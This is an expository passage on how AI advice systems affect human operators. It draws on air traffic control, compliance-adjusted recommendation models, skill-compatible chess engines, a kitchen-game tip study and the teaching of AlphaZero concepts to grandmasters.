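The MAHALO project used computer models in place of replays. In Westin, Borst and colleagues' *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden each solved 36 conflicts alone. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the patterns in that controller's own solutions. Group advice came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions. Optimized advice came from a program that ignored the controllers' habits and tried to keep aircraft apart with the smallest possible detours.

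Each recommendation came with one of three levels of explanation. The lowest was a line showing the new heading. The middle level added the solution space diagram described earlier, and the highest also added a sentence that included the distance the program aimed to keep between the aircraft.

The researchers analysed data from 32 controllers, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each worked with two traffic scenarios, and the kind of advice they agreed with most varied between them.

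| Simulation | Scenario | Controllers' agreement with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | A | Higher for optimized than for personal or group |
| Italy | B | No significant overall difference |
| Sweden | A | Higher for personal and optimized than for group |
| Sweden | B | Higher for personal and group than for optimized |

In the first Italian scenario, controllers even rated the optimized advice as more like their own solution than the advice meant to imitate them, so the personal advice was evidently a poor imitation. The researchers had only six solutions from each controller for each conflict, too few to train a model, so they looked for patterns instead. But most controllers had varied in which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much distance they left.

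The optimized advice also differed between countries. Its target separation between aircraft was about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden, while the required minimum is 5. Swedish controllers who thought 10 miles excessive may have had good reason to prefer their own solution.

The level of explanation had no significant effect overall. The researchers then divided the controllers by how close their usual distance was to the distance the optimized advice aimed for. Controllers whose usual distance was close to it tended to like the advice as much or more when they saw more explanation, while the others tended to like it less. In the second Swedish scenario, with the fullest explanation, the controllers whose usual distance was further from the target changed the planned distance by a median of 3.2 miles, compared with 1.1 miles for the rest. These groups had only seven or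 nine members and the pattern had exceptions, so it needs another test.

The pattern is plausible, though. A line on a screen doesn't show a controller how far apart the aircraft will pass. If she usually leaves 7 miles and reads that the program's target is 10, she knows exactly what she disagrees with. The explanation helps her make an informed decision, even though it makes her less likely to accept the advice and doesn't show whether 7 miles or 10 is better.

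### What matching costs

An adviser that imitated the operator perfectly would usually be useless. If Microsoft's diagnostic system had always given the doctor's own answer, doctors might have accepted every recommendation, but it would have been no more accurate than they were.

Matching also repeats the operator's mistakes, as Westin and colleagues acknowledge in the 2015 paper. It might help an inconsistent controller by reminding her on a bad day of what she usually does. But if she usually makes a particular mistake, the machine will recommend it to her.

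She may then become more confident in it, like the doctor in the earlier Bayesian example whose favourite diagnosis the machine confirmed. But if the machine is copying her, its agreement is not evidence. Westin raises this as an ethical concern, because matching can make people trust a system more without making it more reliable.

Matching advice to each operator's style may also make teamwork harder. A controller who takes over a colleague's airspace mid-shift has to understand what the colleague was doing and why. That is easier if everyone follows the same procedures than if each person's software supports a personal style.

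### Good advice that people seldom follow

Partial matching can still be worthwhile if it makes the operator much more likely to follow the advice. Suppose her usual action is worth 50. The best advice is worth 100, but she follows it only 20% of the time, because it looks odd to her. Simpler advice is worth 80, and she follows it 80% of the time. The expected values are

best advice: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60

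simpler advice: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74

The value of advice is its improvement over the operator's usual action, multiplied by the chance that she follows it. The best advice improves on her usual action by 50, but she follows it only 20% of the time, so its value is 10. The simpler advice improves on it by 30 and she follows it 80% of the time, so its value is 24. The best advice would have the higher value if she followed it more than 48% of the time. If a better explanation or some training could achieve that, the designer should keep the best advice. The simpler advice also gives her a worse result, 80 instead of 100, on the occasions when she would have followed the best advice.

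The online retailer Alibaba has tried something similar in its warehouses, where a program recommends a box for each order and workers sometimes choose a different one. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a study by Sun and colleagues that changed the recommendation for orders on which workers were more likely than not to overrule it. Workers departed from the recommendations 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

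In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's own model, which deals with a different problem, the operator follows every recommendation with the same probability, θ, and otherwise does what she usually does. If decisions don't affect one another, θ doesn't change which advice is best, because it reduces the benefit of all advice in the same proportion. In the example, if she followed both kinds of advice 20% of the time, the best advice would give 60 and the simpler advice 56.

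The problem arises when one decision sets up the next. Suppose a doctor's usual treatment is worth 100. A new drug is worth 110 if she starts it and then lowers the dose at the next visit, as the machine advises. If she starts the drug but leaves the dose alone, as she usually would, the result is worth 0. She follows 80% of recommendations. The expected value of advising the new drug is

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 0) = 90.4

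This is worse than having no adviser, even though every recommendation was correct and she followed most of them. The new drug would be worth advising only if she followed more than 91% of recommendations.

A program can allow for this by working backwards from the last decision. At each step it uses

value of the situation = θ × value of the best action to recommend + (1 − θ) × value of the usual action

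where the value of each action includes everything expected to follow from it. For the doctor, starting the drug is worth only 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 0 = 88, so the program should recommend the usual treatment.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss from ignoring this problem can be arbitrarily large for any θ strictly between 0 and 1. If the model is accurate, advice adjusted for θ never does worse than the operator's usual practice. In a simulated maintenance problem, where the operator would otherwise never repair the machine, ordinary advice lost up to 13.3% of the value that adjusted advice could achieve. Ordinary advice needed no adjustment when the operator followed at least 88% of it. A designer who doesn't know θ can plan for its lowest plausible value.

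An extension of the model lets θ depend on the recommendation, which would cover the choice between the best advice and the simpler advice. But the basic model treats refusals as random, so it does not distinguish a doctor who refuses the drug because she has noticed an allergy from one who refuses out of habit. A program that responds by giving both doctors more conventional advice does not take the allergy into account.

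### Chess moves that a weaker partner can continue

Chess players sometimes copy a strong move from a computer and then can't find the right way to continue. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built chess engines for games in which a strong player and a weak one play on the same side.

In one version, a coin toss before each move decides which partner plays it, and the partners can't consult each other. In the other, called "hand and brain", the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with it. The weak partner on both teams was Maia, a program trained to play like people, in this case those near the 20th percentile on a popular chess website. The opposing team's strong partner was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

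One new engine looked two turns ahead, allowed for either the strong or the weak player making each move, and chose the move with the best average result. Its team scored 66.5% in the coin-toss version, counting a draw as half a win. The same engine scored 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Another engine scored about 60% in hand and brain and less than 1% in ordinary chess.

The researchers measured how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning in the coin-toss games. The first engine's own moves reduced it by an average of 1.37 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.16 for Leela's. But its weak partner's moves reduced it by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner, and this improvement outweighed the engine's slightly worse moves.

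This is less encouraging for advisers than it looks, because part of that gap came from the engine creating difficult positions for the weak player on the other team, and a doctor has no opponent. In hand and brain, the version closer to giving advice, the most successful engine led its own partner to play slightly worse moves and seems to have gained from the other team's mistakes.

The approach also depends on a good model of the weak partner. The researchers paired the first engine with imitations of 23 individual players and used a general model of players with a similar rating to predict these partners' moves. The engine's median score fell to 53.3%, though it still won significantly more than half of the points with 18 of the 23. An engine trained to play alongside Maia lost when its new partner was equally weak but played in a very different style. All the partners were programs, and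 Hamade and colleagues left tests with people for later.

### Short tips in a virtual kitchen

The alternative is to leave the best advice as it is and teach people why it works, or at least that it works. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) tried this with a computer game about running a kitchen. The player assigns workers to chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few steps as possible. Workers differ in speed, so it can be better to leave someone idle than to give them a job they do slowly.

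In the harder version, players spent two rounds with a chef, a sous-chef and a server, then four more without the chef. The best strategy now required the server to cook twice. That looked wrong to players, because the server cooked slowly and they had just learned not to give the server cooking tasks.

To find a useful tip, the researchers first had a program work out how to play perfectly. They then took the recorded decisions of 172 earlier players and calculated the benefit of each simple rule:

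benefit of a tip = sum of [Q(action under the tip) − Q(action the player took)]

Here Q is the value of taking an action and then playing perfectly. The calculation ranks tips that fix serious mistakes above tips that fix common but harmless ones. It assumes that players follow the tip and that doing so doesn't greatly change the situations they meet later.

Another 1,011 people then played with one of three tips or with none:

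| Source of the tip | Tip |
|---|---|
| Greatest calculated benefit | Server should cook twice |
| Earlier players' favourite | Server should cook once |
| Imitating perfect play, regardless of benefit | Sous-chef should plate twice |

In the last round, 19% of players with the first tip played perfectly, compared with less than 1% in each of the other groups. The first-tip group finished in 37.1 steps on average, when perfect play takes 34. Players without a tip needed all four rounds to reach the level this group reached in its first. The third tip made players do worse than no tip.

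People followed "cook twice" less often than "cook once", which made more sense to them, but those shown "cook twice" still did better because "cook once" was wrong. In the worked example, by contrast, the simpler advice led to better results because people were much more likely to follow it. Which kind of advice is better therefore depends on how often people follow it and how much it helps when they do, and a designer has to measure both.

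People also followed the tip more as the rounds went on, and worked out parts of the strategy that weren't in it. It helped that they saw their results within minutes and could test an odd suggestion. A stock planner who waits months for sales figures can't learn from a tip so easily. Players also had only one sentence to remember, and it applied in every round. A tip like that can improve someone's usual decisions, but it won't help them tell which of a machine's recommendations are wrong.

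### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Once a program has found the best strategy for a kitchen, it is easy to describe that strategy in a sentence. But much of what a trained model has learned is not in words, and experts may have no name for it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero and teach it to four of the world's best chess players.

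AlphaZero's neural network represents each position it evaluates as a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, so that a position has more of the concept the further it lies in that direction. They searched for directions that were associated with particular plans and used as few of the numbers as possible. They kept a concept only if it contained something found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another program could learn it from examples.

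The researchers had no words for these concepts, so they taught them with chess puzzles. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
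| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved it further, to a square where an enemy pawn could attack it, and then back to the grandmaster's square. This apparent detour drew the pawn forward, which weakened the defence around the enemy king. After seeing the moves that followed, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained why it worked. On new puzzles about the same concept, this player's score rose from zero to two out of four.

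The table's percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. The result is promising, but the study was very small. All four players had the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second test. They may also have learned to guess what AlphaZero would play without fully understanding why.

Some lessons failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but missed its move in a new puzzle on the same concept afterwards. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, perhaps because they were more comfortable with familiar strategies. So knowing about an unfamiliar option isn't always enough for someone to choose it.

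The grandmasters had advantages that most operators lack. They could play through the moves after a surprising one and see what it achieved, and they already knew nearly everything else about the game. A doctor can't replay a patient's illness with a different treatment. But where teaching does work, it removes the original difficulty, because the operator can now predict or check for herself advice that used to lie outside her mental model of the task.

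### Matching first and diverging later

The 2015 paper on air traffic control suggests combining the two approaches. A new system would at first give advice that matched the controller's own solutions. As she came to trust it, the system would gradually recommend better solutions that differed from hers, acting as a kind of trainer. Westin and colleagues describe this as hypothetical. Neither MUFASA nor the follow-up tested it. MAHALO did not test it either, because its controllers saw all three kinds of advice in a mixed order.

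Operators may accept unfamiliar advice more readily if the system introduces it gradually. People discount advice that is far from their own answer, so several small changes may meet less resistance than one large one. A controller who has used a system for months may also be more willing to trust it when it first suggests something odd.

However, she would have gained that trust by watching the system agree with her, which is little evidence of how reliable it is when it disagrees. A bad adviser could gain her trust in the same way. It would be safer to show her how solutions that differed from hers had turned out on past traffic, and let her trust develop from that record.

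Lehner and Zirk's experiment suggested that a person works best with a machine if she understands its procedure but keeps a different one of her own. If the training taught a controller to solve every conflict as the machine does, she would readily accept its good advice but would be less likely to notice when it was wrong. A trial of the proposal would therefore have to include some wrong advice after the system begins to diverge, because a rise in acceptance alone could mean either that controllers had learned something or that they had stopped checking.
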